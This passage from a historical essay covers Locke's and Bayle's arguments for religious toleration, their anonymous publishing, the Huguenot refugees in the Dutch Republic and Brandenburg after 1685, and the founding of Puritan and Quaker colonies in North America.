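4. Every ruler considers his own religion true. A general right to enforce the true religion would therefore permit Catholic kings to persecute Protestants, and Muslim rulers to persecute Christians.

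Locke concluded that rulers should leave worship alone unless it damages the public's worldly interests. They may still pass laws that incidentally restrict it. For example, if disease has reduced the number of cattle, a government can ban their slaughter, even though a sect that sacrifices them will have to stop.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, attacked Locke's claim that force cannot produce belief. He conceded that a fine cannot convince anyone directly, but argued that most people inherit their religion without much thought and that a penalty might make them reconsider it. Goldie notes that some modern interpreters think Locke never found a convincing answer. Proast's point weakens Locke's case, but it does much less damage to his argument about rulers who disagree over which religion is true, because a penalty that makes a dissenter think again in England could do the same to a Protestant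 in France.

Locke would have tolerated Jews, Muslims and pagans, but not atheists. He thought that people who did not fear God had no reason to keep promises or oaths. He also refused toleration to any church whose members owed obedience to a foreign ruler. His example was a Muslim bound to obey the Mufti of Constantinople, but English readers would have thought of Catholics and the pope.

Vernon describes Locke's exclusion of Catholics from toleration as political. Goldie thinks it was also conditional. On his reading, Locke objected to the beliefs that a pope could depose a heretical king and that Catholics need not keep faith with heretics, so Catholics who gave up both could be tolerated. In the eighteenth century, Catholics used this argument to claim toleration for themselves. It would have helped an English Catholic little in 1689, because he had to persuade suspicious officials that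 he did not hold these beliefs.

### How the English text appeared legally

In November 1688 William III, the Dutch stadholder, landed in England with an army, and James fled. Locke returned in February 1689. Parliament passed the Toleration Act in May, and that year William Popple, an English merchant with unorthodox religious views, translated Locke's *Epistola* as *A letter concerning toleration*. The title page has the words "Licensed, Octob. 3. 1689" and the address of a London bookseller, Awnsham Churchill.

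The Licensing Act of 1662 was still in force, so a book Locke had written in hiding reached English readers with a censor's approval. The Act let the censor ask for an author's name but didn't require it on the title page.

Locke had taken refuge in the Dutch Republic, where he met Limborch and where the Latin text was printed. But the English *Letter* did not reach its readers through the Dutch haven. Popple's version could appear in London, without being smuggled in, because a military invasion had changed the government. The translation did not help to bring about the Toleration Act, which Parliament had passed months earlier.

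It is hard to say what would have happened if James had kept his throne. In 1687 he had suspended the laws against religious dissent, for Catholics as well as Protestants, and had encouraged writers to defend the policy, so he would not necessarily have objected to a plea for toleration. But Locke's plea treated Catholics as potential traitors, and James had tried to have him arrested, so Locke would probably have needed a foreign press.

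Locke's part in the translation is disputed. He said in his will that Popple had made it "without my privity", which most naturally means without his knowledge. But in June 1689 he had told Limborch that an Englishman was translating the book, so he knew about it before publication. After studying neglected documents, the historian Mario Montuori concluded that Locke followed Popple's work closely and edited the second English edition himself. That edition of *A letter concerning toleration* came out in 1690, described as "corrected" and again without an author's name. Montuori therefore thought the Latin and English texts had equal authority, and he put Locke's denial down to modesty.

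Another explanation is that "privity" meant taking part, and Locke meant only that he had not asked for the translation. This would fit his letter to Limborch, but not Montuori's claim that Locke supervised the work. Vernon points out that Popple added references to the dragoons whom Louis XIV used against Protestants, and that Locke did not object. That suggests Locke approved of the changes, but he could have accepted them afterwards without having seen a draft.

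Locke left his name off the book even though it was published legally. In 1690 he discovered that Limborch had named him as the author to a mutual friend, and he sent Limborch an angry letter. Limborch replied that people in England already knew, and that he could not lie when asked directly. Meanwhile Locke was answering Proast under the name Philanthropus, "lover of mankind", and discussing the author of the first *Letter* as if he were someone else. He acknowledged the work only in an addition to his will in September 1704, a few weeks before he died.

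Locke published all his political works anonymously, so habit was part of the reason. He also had reason to be cautious, because James was fighting in Ireland with French help in 1690 and might return. Locke had accepted a government post, and his *Letter* went much further than the government's Toleration Act, which left the Church of England's privileges intact and gave no protection to people who denied the Trinity. Locke had argued that the state had no business supporting any religion, and critics later accused him of denying the Trinity himself. By 1690 he probably had more to fear from churchmen and politicians on the winning side than from a foreign police force.

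### Jacob Bayle's death

Bayle was a pastor's son from the south of France. He became a Catholic in 1669, while studying with the Jesuits at Toulouse, and returned to Protestantism in 1670. French law punished such "relapsed heretics" severely, so he fled to Geneva. He later returned to France and spelled his name "Bèle" to avoid recognition (Kilcullen and Kukathas, *Bayle & Religious Conflict*). In 1675 he became professor of philosophy at the Protestant academy in Sedan, with the support of the theologian Pierre Jurieu. Louis XIV closed the academy in 1681, and both men moved to Rotterdam, where the city gave them chairs at its new Illustrious School.

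In 1682 Bayle published the *General Criticism*, a reply to a hostile history of Calvinism by the Catholic writer Louis Maimbourg. Maimbourg had defended the right of Catholic rulers to oppress Protestants while denying Protestant rulers the same right over Catholics. Bayle answered that if the true religion had a right to oppress others, every religion that believed itself true would claim it. He considered this result absurd and concluded that no religion could have such a right.

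Bayle left his name off the book and gave the place of publication as Villefranche, a common French place name that means "free town". The book sold well among Protestants and even pleased some Catholics. In March 1683 the Paris hangman burned it in public, which increased sales.

Neither the missing name nor the false imprint hid Bayle's identity from the French authorities for long. They could not reach him in Rotterdam, but in 1685 they imprisoned his elder brother, Jacob, who died in his cell on 12 November, a few weeks after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes.

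As a Protestant minister, Jacob might have suffered that year anyway, but Kilcullen and Kukathas attribute his imprisonment to the *General Criticism*, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003). Living in Rotterdam protected Bayle but not his brother in France. If a government was willing to punish relatives, an exile with family at home needed secrecy almost as much as a writer who had never left.

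### The invention of John Fox

Bayle hid his identity more thoroughly when he published his *Philosophical Commentary* in 1686. He presented it as a French translation of an English work by "John Fox of Bruggs" and claimed it was printed at Canterbury, although it came out in Holland.

Bayle also used his own journal to support the story. Since 1684 he had edited the *Nouvelles de la République des Lettres*, which reviewed new books for readers across Europe. Nicholas, in *Aspects of English Thought in Bayle's Nouvelles de la République des Lettres*, found that the journal's August 1686 issue listed the *Commentary* as a translation from Fox, published in Canterbury.

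An English origin was also good publicity. Nicholas explains that English writers were known for boldness, especially in theology, and that publishers attracted readers by describing a book as translated from English. In France, booksellers could not openly sell or display the *Nouvelles*, but copies circulated by post and from hand to hand. The disguise therefore helped to hide Bayle, who could not read English, while advertising his book.

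*A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23* (2005) includes a 1708 notice in which the publisher of the first English translation gave two reasons why Bayle had posed as an English writer. The publisher said that the book's reasoning was deep and abstract in a way people associated with English writers, and that Bayle did not want anyone to suspect he had written it. Bayle had even changed his style by using obsolete and newly invented words. But the publisher warned readers that Bayle sometimes forgot to write as an Englishman, as when he described the Anabaptists, a radical Protestant sect, in a way that suited Holland better than England.

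Kilcullen and Kukathas give a more personal motive, which is that Bayle wanted to stay on good terms with Jurieu. The two men had already begun to drift apart. Jurieu had written his own reply to Maimbourg and was jealous because readers preferred Bayle's. The dates support this explanation. Bayle's father and both his brothers were dead by the end of 1685, so the French king had few relatives left to use against him. But Jurieu taught at the same school as Bayle and had influence in the French-speaking church.

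### What Bayle argued

The title of the *Commentary* refers to a verse in Luke's Gospel. In a parable, a man whose invited guests have refused to come to his feast tells his servant to go out to the roads and "compel them to come in". Christians since Augustine had cited the verse to justify forced conversion, and Bayle set out to show that Christ could not have meant this:

1. God is the source of reason as well as Scripture, so any reading that makes God command something plainly wrong must be mistaken.
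2. It is always a sin to do what one believes God forbids. To force someone to act against his conscience is therefore to force him to sin.
3. A person who has searched honestly for the truth must follow his conscience even if he has reached the wrong answer, because he cannot tell a sincere error from the truth.
4. Persecutors and their victims both believe that they are right, so neither side can settle the dispute by claiming that truth gives it special rights.

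Bayle therefore gave a mistaken conscience the same rights as a correct one. He had explained the idea a year earlier with a story about a master who goes away and orders his servant to admit only people who carry a certificate with a particular mark. The servant must refuse the master's son if he comes without a certificate, and must admit a thief who has a convincing forgery. He has a duty to examine each certificate carefully, but after that he can only act on his own judgment. Bayle thought people were in the same position when judging religious truth.

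Bayle proposed a test for whether an action was plainly wrong. People should set aside their own interests and local customs, imagine a country where nobody had ever done such a thing, and ask whether its inhabitants would adopt it after careful thought. He did not think they would adopt persecution. Prison and beatings were more likely to make a victim hate God than love him, so they could not achieve what persecutors claimed to want.

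Kilcullen and Kukathas consider Bayle's case deeper than Locke's in many ways. Locke assumed that government exists only to protect worldly interests, which a king who felt responsible for his subjects' souls would deny. Bayle tried to start from beliefs that persecutors already held, such as that acting against conscience is a sin. This gives him an advantage, although his opponents could still deny that a heretic's mistake was innocent. Augustine had taught that religious error was a punishment for original sin. Bayle replied that the disputed doctrines were too difficult for ordinary people, sinful or not, to settle.

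Bayle's principles covered Catholics, Jews, Muslims and Christians of every sect, but they protected atheists less fully. In an earlier book about comets, he had argued that atheists could be virtuous and that a society of atheists could survive, so he did not share Locke's view that they were bound to be untrustworthy. But in the *Commentary* he allowed magistrates to punish an atheist for spreading his opinions, because a man who did not believe in God could not claim that God had told him to speak.

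### The sincere persecutor

Bayle's defence of the mistaken conscience raised an awkward problem. If everyone must follow a sincere conscience, then a bishop who studies the matter for years and honestly concludes that God wants him to imprison heretics seems obliged to persecute them.

Bayle first replied that such a person is unlikely to be sincere, since anyone who finds violence acceptable has probably been careless or let his passions mislead him. He also argued that persecution stirs up hatred and anger, which are sins in themselves and lead to others. Finally, he argued that society must restrain even a sincere persecutor. People should try to correct his error by argument and must not persecute him in return, but they should make sure he never has the power to act on his beliefs.

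The first two replies imply that fewer persecutors are honest, but they do not show that an honest one cannot exist. The last is the most useful in practice, but it relies on public safety, and Bayle's theory of conscience alone cannot explain why the bishop should give way. This appeal to safety also brings Bayle closer to Locke, who refused to tolerate Catholics because he thought their beliefs endangered other people. Bayle was gentler, wanting to keep would-be persecutors from power without punishing their worship. Governments could still abuse either rule by exaggerating the danger.

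Modern scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think it undermines Bayle's moral argument and leaves him dependent on a political solution, while others think he answered it or that it was always weak.

### Jurieu and the *Avis aux réfugiés*

Jurieu wrote a book against the *Commentary*, although he pretended not to know the author. He held the traditional Calvinist view that persecution was wrong when Catholics did it to Protestants, but right in defence of the true faith. Bayle had argued that heretics had as much right to persecute the orthodox as the orthodox had to persecute them, which left Jurieu's party with no special right to persecute. Bayle replied in a supplement in 1688. For a time, pretending not to know whom they were arguing with may have made it easier for the two professors to remain colleagues.

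The peace ended after the *Avis aux réfugiés* ("Advice to the Refugees") appeared in 1690, again anonymously. The writer posed as a Catholic in France advising a Protestant friend abroad. He suggested that the refugees go into quarantine before coming home, to rid themselves of two vices they had picked up in exile. These were the habit of writing abusive satires and the republican belief that subjects could take up arms against their king.

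This was provocative to publish in 1690, when the Republic was at war with Louis XIV and William III had recently taken the English throne from James II. Jurieu enthusiastically supported William, and his hopes for French Protestants depended on a Protestant victory. In 1691 he publicly accused Bayle of writing the *Avis*.

In the autumn of 1690 Bayle told a correspondent that public rumour blamed the *Avis* on Daniel de Larroque, a former Protestant refugee who had just become a Catholic and gone back to France. Hickson and Lennon (2009), in *The Real Significance of Bayle's Authorship of the Avis*, suspect that Bayle was trying to mislead people. Most readers had accepted Bayle as the author by 1730, but twentieth-century scholars reopened the question, and Éric Briggs made a strong case for Larroque.

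Gianluca Mori tried to settle the authorship of the *Avis* in his 2007 edition. He pointed out that the *Avis* often discusses English affairs but never cites a book in English. It even uses a French translation of a travel book that Larroque had reviewed in English. This would be odd for Larroque, who had studied at Oxford, but natural for Bayle. Mori also found that, of the 121 works cited in the *Avis*, Bayle had cited 112 elsewhere.

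Hickson and Lennon agree that Bayle was very probably the sole author, but they object to this count because Mori included books that Bayle cited only after 1690. Only 42 of the 121 appear in his earlier writings, and the number falls to 14 without authors any scholar might have owned, such as Cicero and Ovid. The count is therefore weak evidence of which books Bayle had access to when the *Avis* was written, and it leaves open the possibility that Larroque helped him find sources. They put more weight on the content, because Bayle consistently opposed armed resistance to kings and had made similar criticisms of Protestants in an anonymous pamphlet of 1689.

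If Bayle did write the *Avis*, he was hiding his authorship from the refugees around him and from the Dutch city that paid his salary, not from the French government. A Catholic king had little reason to punish an author who told Protestants to obey him, and an edition came out in Paris in 1692.

In 1693 the Rotterdam council abolished Bayle's post. Kilcullen and Kukathas say that Jurieu persuaded it to do so. Besides attacking Bayle over the *Avis*, Jurieu had used Bayle's book about comets to accuse him of atheism. Politics probably helped too, since William had recently replaced some councillors with his own supporters. Jurieu could do Bayle serious harm without proving that he wrote the *Avis*, as a court might have required, because the council could dismiss a professor simply for causing too much trouble.

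### What anonymity added to exile

| Work | Author on the title page | Imprint |
|---|---|---|
| *General Criticism* (1682) | No name | False: Villefranche |
| *Philosophical Commentary* (1686) | "John Fox of Bruggs" | False: Canterbury |
| *Epistola de Tolerantia* (1689) | Initials only | Genuine: Gouda |
| *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) | No name | Genuine: London |
| *Avis aux réfugiés* (1690) | No name | False: "Jacques le Censeur", Amsterdam |

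Exile had put Locke and Bayle beyond the ordinary reach of their own kings, but anonymity could still help protect relatives who lived under the old ruler, as long as nobody discovered the author. It could also help protect a writer from his own side, such as a jealous colleague or his church. This mattered particularly for books about toleration, because both men were asking their fellow Protestants to give up a power that many of them wanted to keep.

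Anonymity gave weak protection, however. Few people could have written as Bayle did, and readers knew his writing from his many books. Locke told hardly anyone, but his secret still got out within about a year. The consequences depended on who found out and what they could do about it. The disclosure embarrassed Locke, who was living under a friendly government, while a similar discovery led to Jacob Bayle's death.

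After Bayle lost his post, his publisher, Reinier Leers, gave him a small annuity, and he spent the next few years on his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*. It appeared at Rotterdam in December 1696 with his name on the title page, and the first edition sold out within months. The governing body of Rotterdam's French-speaking church then objected that he had been too kind to atheists and too hard on King David. Bayle toned down several articles for the second edition and added four "clarifications" to satisfy his critics.

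## Refuge in a host state: the Huguenots after 1685

When Locke hid in Amsterdam in 1685, he depended on a physician who took him in and on magistrates who made little effort to find him. The thousands of Huguenots who reached Dutch towns over the following months came openly. Provincial governments voted money for their pastors, and town councils offered their craftsmen citizenship and tax exemptions.

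Refuge of this kind was a bargain between a group and its host. Dutch towns wanted skilled workers, the ruler of Brandenburg wanted people to fill his empty houses, and William III wanted help turning opinion against Louis XIV. A refugee with something to offer was in a stronger position than a solitary exile, because his host had a reason to keep him and often put its promises in writing. But the host could break those promises if there were too many refugees or they brought less than it had expected.

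### The Revocation and the people who stayed

Louis XIV had been cutting back the Huguenots' rights since 1661. In June 1680 he forbade Catholics to become Protestants and threatened to close any church that admitted them. Van der Linden (2011), in *Predikanten in ballingschap*, explains that such laws gave local officials and clergy legal grounds for shutting churches and prosecuting pastors. In 1681, beginning in Poitou, the king's officers lodged soldiers in Protestant homes with orders to harass the families until they converted. This practice became known as the dragonnades, after the dragoons who carried it out. By October 1685 only about fifteen Protestant churches still stood in France, according to de Boer (2019) in *Religious Persecution and Transnational Compassion in the Dutch Vernacular Press 1655-1745*.

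On 17 October Louis revoked the Edict of Nantes. He banned Protestant worship, ordered the destruction of the remaining churches and forbade Protestants to leave the country. He justified the revocation by claiming that their religion had died out in France, so a law tolerating it served no purpose. As de Boer points out, the ban on leaving shows that this was untrue. Anyone caught at the border risked the galleys, and *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung 2014) also lists life imprisonment and death as penalties.

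Most French Protestants stayed and became Catholics, at least officially. Van der Linden estimates that there were about a million before the Revocation and that about 100,000 fled. De Boer gives 150,000 fugitives, and Hornung and Banks both give about 200,000. On these figures, between a tenth and a fifth left.

Many of the rest had little choice. A fugitive needed money and strength for the journey and a way past the guards, so the poor, old and ill were much less likely to get out. The French ambassador at The Hague, the Count d'Avaux, reported seeing Huguenot merchants who had escaped dressed as peasants and beggars, with two or three thousand gold coins on them. Living near the sea also helped. In 1687 a refugee described Rotterdam as nearly French because so many people had come from Rouen and Dieppe. The ruler of Brandenburg had agents at Amsterdam and Frankfurt to help refugees, but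 they could help only those who had already crossed the border.

Pastors were exempt from the ban on leaving France. Louis gave them two weeks to convert or leave, and those who left had to abandon their property and any child aged eight or over. Élie Benoist, a pastor who settled in Delft, thought the king's ministers feared that pastors who stayed might urge their congregations to resist, and that punishing them would make them martyrs.

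About three quarters of France's 870 or so pastors left, on van der Linden's figures, and 405 of them went to the Dutch Republic. Musée protestant's *The Refuge in the United Provinces and the Republic of Letters* also counts theology professors, and gives 680 departures and 460 arrivals in the Republic. It calls this 60 per cent, but 460 of 680 is 68 per cent. On either count, well over half went to the Republic. The exception for pastors also meant that trained writers and preachers made up a much higher proportion of the refugees than of the population they had left. Louis had removed the men most likely to strengthen resistance at home, and most of them went to the country with the busiest presses in Europe.

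The total number of refugees who reached the Republic is harder to establish, because nobody at the time made a systematic count. Van der Linden and de Boer both give 35,000, while Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge in the United Provinces* gives 50,000 to 75,000. Gibbs, in *Some Intellectual and Political Influences of the Huguenot Emigrés*, accepts about 70,000, give or take 20,000, as a working figure, but calls it a scholar's guess based on earlier guesses. He thinks a full count will never be possible, but local records can correct the wilder impressions. Rotterdam was described as "nearly French", but one historian estimated from baptisms and marriages that Huguenots made up about 5 per cent of its population in 1687, or some 2,500 people.

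### What the hosts offered

The refugees found churches in the Republic that already held services in French. Protestants from the southern Netherlands had founded these Walloon churches in the late sixteenth century, after fleeing Spanish persecution. The Amsterdam congregation grew from an average of 3,480 members in the early 1680s to more than 6,000 in the years after the Revocation, so it needed more ministers.

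Amsterdam, followed by other towns, advertised for refugees in gazettes that circulated in France. Town councils promised tax exemptions, free citizenship, easy entry to the guilds and financial help for craftsmen who had nothing. They hoped the newcomers would set up industries to replace French imports. They also felt sympathy for fellow Calvinists, but Gibbs finds that self-interest was just as prominent and sometimes outweighed it. Leiden asked the preachers of its French church to help attract suitable immigrants. In 1682 it turned away one group because they were too poor to bring the town much business.

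Brandenburg offered more. Its ruler, Frederick William, was a Calvinist with mostly Lutheran subjects, and his lands had still not recovered from the Thirty Years' War, which had ended in 1648. Three weeks after the Revocation he issued the Edict of Potsdam, which promised refugees:

- entry without customs duties;
- free use of abandoned houses and land;
- fifteen years without taxes, except on consumption;
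- ten years, later fifteen, free from guild restrictions;
- loans and materials for setting up workshops.

Huguenots in Brandenburg-Prussia could form colonies with their own churches and, in the larger colonies, their own courts and schools. Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots settled there. But by February 1686, four months after the Revocation, Frederick William was refusing to admit unskilled workers.

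Pastors had no trade to live by and depended mainly on governments that wanted French-speaking congregations to have ministers. In January 1686 the States of Holland set aside 25,000 guilders a year for seventy pastors in the southern part of the province. A married pastor received 400 guilders and a bachelor 250, while a regular town minister in Holland earned about 850. Zeeland agreed to pay for another twelve pastors.

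Jean Claude did much better. He had been the minister of Charenton, the Protestant church outside Paris, and was probably the most famous pastor in France. Louis gave him only 24 hours to leave. When William III heard that several German princes wanted Claude at their courts, he told Holland's chief official to keep him in The Hague at any cost. A committee of the States secretly granted Claude 1,400 guilders a year.

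In April 1686 d'Avaux discovered that William had, in return, asked Claude to write *Les plaintes des protestans*, an account of the persecution that called for the restoration of the Edict of Nantes. The book came out anonymously with the imprint of the fictitious Pierre Marteau of Cologne, and Dutch, English and German versions followed within the year. D'Avaux thought it read like a manifesto for a religious war. Louis replied that trying to seize the book would only make people read it, the same argument Dutch officials usually gave foreign diplomats.

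### When the posts ran out

By May 1686 the Dutch provinces were supporting 120 French pastors, and the synod of the Walloon churches reported that another 102 were living in great poverty. Holland eventually funded posts for 35 more, but ruled that the church would need written permission to fill any of these posts that fell vacant. In 1695 it stopped filling such vacancies.

Most pastors had no other trade, and many thought ordinary work beneath them. Some became chaplains to the French-speaking regiments that fought Louis between 1689 and 1697. Others competed for the few pulpits. In 1688 the burgomasters of The Hague granted a refugee minister, Joseph Carnéli, 200 guilders a year and ordered the Walloon church to let him take his turn at preaching. Its ministers refused. One of them was Jean Claude's son Isaac, who had come from France in 1682 and waited three years for a post. In 1690,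 of fourteen refugee ministers in The Hague, three had regular posts, five had pensions and six had neither.

While he was waiting himself, Isaac had thought of emigrating to America. His father, who regarded Quakers as a wild sect, reminded him that Pennsylvania was full of them and told him to consider Carolina only as a last resort.

Craftsmen also lost some of what the towns had promised. Amsterdam's tradesmen complained that the refugees were treated too generously, and in 1690 the city ended the tax exemptions for all but recent arrivals. It withdrew more favours after 1695, when a silk manufacturer it had backed heavily went bankrupt. The manufacturer, Pierre Bayle, had the same name as the philosopher whom Rotterdam had dismissed in 1693. Church collections for the refugees had been shrinking since 1688.

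Disappointment was part of the reason. Gibbs concludes that Huguenot skills and capital helped some Dutch industries temporarily and, at best, slowed the decline of the economy as a whole. The Republic was already a rich manufacturing country, so French weavers had less to teach there than in Brandenburg.

### Measuring what Brandenburg gained

Hornung tested whether Brandenburg and the other Prussian lands did any better, using two sets of records. The first was a list of Huguenots living in each town in 1700. The second was a government survey of 1802 that recorded the workers, looms, raw materials and output of 750 textile manufactories. He then estimated an equation of this form:

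ln(output) = a + b₁ ln(workers) + b₂ ln(looms) + b₃ ln(materials) + φ × (Huguenot share of the town) + other factors

The first three terms after the constant control for the size of a manufactory and the inputs it used. The coefficient φ shows whether manufactories in towns with more Huguenots produced goods of greater value from the same inputs a century later. Textile manufactories were about 1.5 per cent more productive in a town with a Huguenot share one percentage point higher. The average share in towns with a colony was 5.8 per cent, which implies a gain of roughly 9 per cent. But the Huguenot share explains little of the variation among manufactories. Raising it by one standard deviation raised productivity by only 0.04 of a standard deviation.

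The pattern could be misleading if officials had sent Huguenots to towns that were already good places to make cloth. Hornung therefore looked for something that had affected where they settled but had no other connection with textiles. He used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War, many of them from plague, because Prussian rulers often sent refugees to depopulated towns. He predicted each town's Huguenot share from these losses, then tested whether a higher predicted share went with higher productivity. He reports substantial long-term effects with this method too.

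The method assumes that wartime deaths affected later textile production only by bringing in Huguenots. That is plausible for plague, but an emptied town also had spare houses and land that might have helped it grow in other ways. Hornung acknowledges that he cannot rule out every such effect. He argues that even if the assumption fails, the result still describes what skilled immigrants did for places with room to grow.

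Training is the most likely explanation for the gain. Many of the refugees' large workshops closed when their subsidies ran out, partly because they made luxuries that few people in Prussia could afford. But the refugees' contracts often required them to teach local apprentices, who kept the skills. This evidence concerns textiles, and Hornung did not measure the spread of religious or political ideas. A Lutheran apprentice could learn to use a French stocking loom without taking an interest in his master's opinions.

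### From refugees to publishers

The refugees spread their ideas mainly through print, often because they needed money. Unemployed pastors and theology students with no prospects still knew French and probably Latin. Gibbs describes how many of them first earned money abroad by correcting proofs and translating, then moved on to better-paid writing. Others sold books. About 80 of the 230 booksellers active in Amsterdam between 1680 and 1725 were Huguenot refugees. Only a handful of the Huguenot and Walloon booksellers are known to have published anything in Dutch, because their main market was people across Europe who read French.

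That public was growing. Many educated people could not read Latin easily, and few on the Continent knew English, so French translations could bring them books written in either language. Pierre Coste, who had intended to become a pastor, translated Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Jean Barbeyrac, a pastor's son who became a law professor at Groningen, translated the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. In one of his introductions, Barbeyrac asked whether the people existed for the prince or the prince for the people. Paul Rapin de Thoyras, a refugee who had tutored an English lord's son, wrote a history of England in French, from which Montesquieu later learned much of what he knew about English politics.

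Refugees also ran many of the journals that held together the Republic of Letters, as scholars called their own community. Its members exchanged letters, books and criticism across borders, and in principle judged an argument without regard to the writer's country or church. Bayle quoted an author who said he was neither French, English nor Spanish, but an inhabitant of the world in the service of truth. Bayle's *Nouvelles de la République des Lettres* reached readers even at the French court. Henri Basnage de Beauval, another refugee, started a successor to it, and Huguenots elsewhere founded journals that reviewed English, German or Italian books for French readers. The journals helped heterodox writers, because someone who could not get a forbidden book might still learn its argument from a review.

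The Protestants who had stayed in France were a more urgent audience for the pastors. Every two weeks Pierre Jurieu published a pastoral letter from Rotterdam to the "brothers who groan in captivity in Babylon", and smugglers took copies across the border. He discussed doctrine, encouraged readers to keep their faith and passed on reports of persecution collected from correspondents across Europe. According to Musée protestant, he eventually called for rebellion against the king. The letters were anonymous, but hardly anyone doubted who wrote them. Jurieu signed other works S.P.J.P.E.P.E.Th.A.R., which readers could fairly easily decode as Pierre Jurieu, pastor and professor of theology at Rotterdam.

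Before the Revocation, many Huguenots had wanted to keep their troubles out of the foreign press, for fear of provoking Louis further. Dutch writers were already using the persecution in 1683 and 1684 to argue about whether to send troops against France. De Boer therefore disagrees with the historian Hans Bots, who thought that Dutch printers issued no pamphlets about the Huguenots before 1685. The Revocation made the Huguenots' caution seem pointless. Between 1685 and 1688 Dutch presses produced more than 150 pamphlets about the persecution, besides Jurieu's letters.

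Many of these pamphlets took the form of letters from France. De Boer suggests that readers trusted a report written on the spot more than a refugee's memories, although refugees had probably carried many of the letters out of the country. Almost all the pamphlets were anonymous, which protected correspondents still living in France.

The writers also had to explain why so many Protestants had given in. Catholics pointed to the shortage of martyrs as proof that Protestantism was false. One pamphleteer insisted that going to Mass amounted to conversion. Another replied that God did not condemn people for being Catholic, Calvinist or Lutheran, so those who had conformed should stop tormenting themselves. The dispute had practical importance for Protestants in France who attended Mass every Sunday, while the refugee pastors who told them to hold out were themselves safe.

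Opponents of the refugees could use the same methods. Richard Simon, a French Catholic biblical scholar, wrote a pamphlet that appeared in 1686 as a letter to Jurieu from the rabbis of Amsterdam. Joseph Athias, the printer of English Bibles, was listed as the publisher, but neither he nor the rabbis were involved. In the pamphlet, Simon accused Jurieu of inventing prophecies of a Protestant revival to stop Huguenots in France from converting.

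D'Avaux was convinced that news of the persecution was changing Dutch policy. Amsterdam's leaders had opposed William III's plans for a war with France. In March 1685 the ambassador advised Louis to offer the city's merchants favours, since he believed they cared more about trade than religion, but three days later he was less sure. By November he reported that the burgomasters had made peace with William, some out of religious feeling and others because of public anger. De Boer warns that d'Avaux disliked the Revocation and may have exaggerated its effects to persuade the king. But Gibbs also thinks that Huguenot accounts of the persecution helped to reconcile Amsterdam with William.

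Even so, the refugees were not completely free to publish. In March 1686 the States General banned works about the persecution, which risked a quarrel with Louis XIV, but printers kept producing them.

### Doctrine among the refugees

In 1678 the Catholic theologian Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet accused Jean Claude's church of inconsistency. Protestants rejected the pope's authority, he said, but their own synods settled disputes and enforced orthodoxy, so they were just as intolerant as Catholics. Claude answered that a synod's authority was limited, because it had to follow Scripture and believers had a duty to check that it did. He wrote that no synod had ever claimed absolute rule over anyone's conscience.

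Claude's distinction was real, but it mattered less to a minister who needed a job. In the Republic, a refugee pastor needed the Walloon synod to declare him eligible before a congregation could appoint him. According to Musée protestant, the synod accepted about half of the 400 or so who came. The shortage of posts may explain much of this, but van der Linden concludes that a minister's religious and political ideas, reputation and contacts all affected his chances. Claude thought that his Paris colleague Pierre Allix had a better chance of a post in London than Isaac did, because Allix was more comfortable with Arminian ideas, the theology of Limborch's Remonstrants. The synod could not imprison a minister for an unusual opinion, but one with a family and no other trade had good reason to keep such opinions to himself.

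The refugees' arrival also made Dutch Catholics less safe, as anger at Louis turned into hostility towards them. The head of their church in the Republic, Johannes van Neercassel, called the Huguenots "buglers of persecution". Gibbs considers this unfair, because Dutch Reformed synods had been demanding stricter enforcement of the laws against Catholics since 1648. But the refugees, and Jurieu in particular, did add to the hostility.

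Refugees still faced limits on what they could say well into the eighteenth century. In 1730 Jacques Saurin, the most admired preacher in the Walloon churches, caused an uproar with a sermon on lying. He argued that Scripture contained examples of God praising and rewarding people who had disguised the truth for good ends, and critics objected that this called God's perfection into question. Huguenot journalists kept the quarrel going in print until the Court of Holland forced them to submit.

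## Founding a new jurisdiction: Puritans and Quakers

Huguenots in the Dutch Republic lived under laws that other people made. Some English dissenters tried to escape such dependence by founding colonies in North America, where their own members would be the magistrates.

The main difference between settling in a host country and founding a colony was control of the courts. A refugee congregation could expel a member for heresy, but it couldn't jail or banish him. The founders of a colony could do both, and could also decide who was allowed in. Dissenters within the colony now faced the kind of hostile majority that the founders had escaped.

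### What a founding needed

Founders needed land and, eventually, authority from England. Without that authority, their courts and land titles had no standing in English law, and a neighbouring colony could claim the territory.

| Colony | English authority | Peoples already living there |
|---|---|---|
| Plymouth (1620) | Patent from the Council for New England, 1621; never a royal charter | Wampanoag |
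| Massachusetts Bay (1630) | Royal charter, 1629 | Massachusett, Pawtucket, Nipmuc |
| Rhode Island (from 1636) | None at first; patent from a parliamentary commission, 1644; royal charter, 1663 | Narragansett, Wampanoag |
| Pennsylvania (1681) | Royal charter, 1681 | Lenape, Susquehannock |

All of this land belonged to the peoples who lived there, listed in the last column. English kings granted it without having acquired it from them. Plymouth stood on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village that an epidemic had emptied a few years earlier. Colonists also often bought land from Native leaders, but the two sides did not always agree on what the leaders had sold. William Penn bought land from the Lenape in the 1680s, and in 1737 his sons used a doubtful old deed to take a huge tract from them. In New England, war in 1675 and 1676 killed thousands of Native people, and the colonists sold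 many captives into slavery.

### Why some Separatists left Leiden

The English Separatists believed the Church of England was beyond repair, so they formed their own congregations. Pilgrim Hall Museum's *William Brewster in 17th Century Documents* quotes William Bradford, later governor of Plymouth (not the Philadelphia printer discussed later), on how they "joined themselves (by a covenant of the Lord)" into a church. They fled to Amsterdam in 1608, found the English congregations there quarrelling, and moved to Leiden the next year.

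Bradford remembered the Leiden years as comfortable, at least spiritually, so persecution does not explain why anyone left. In his history, *Of Plymouth Plantation*, he blamed hard work that aged people early and deterred other English Separatists from joining. Parents also worried that their children were picking up bad habits from the Dutch. The truce with Spain was about to expire, and some of the congregation hoped to spread Christianity in America. Bradford was writing as a founder defending the decision, but the dates partly support him, since the congregation began planning to leave in 1617, two years before English pressure closed Brewster's press.

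The English Separatists in Leiden asked James I to promise them freedom of worship in America. He would not put it in writing, but let them understand that he would leave them alone if they behaved peaceably. They decided to rely on this unofficial tolerance, as they had relied on that of Dutch magistrates.

Most of the congregation stayed in Leiden with John Robinson, their pastor. The *Mayflower* carried 102 passengers in 1620, many of them recruited by the London merchants who paid for the voyage. It landed north of the area that the settlers' patent covered, so the men signed an agreement to form a government and obey its laws. About half the colonists died in the first winter.

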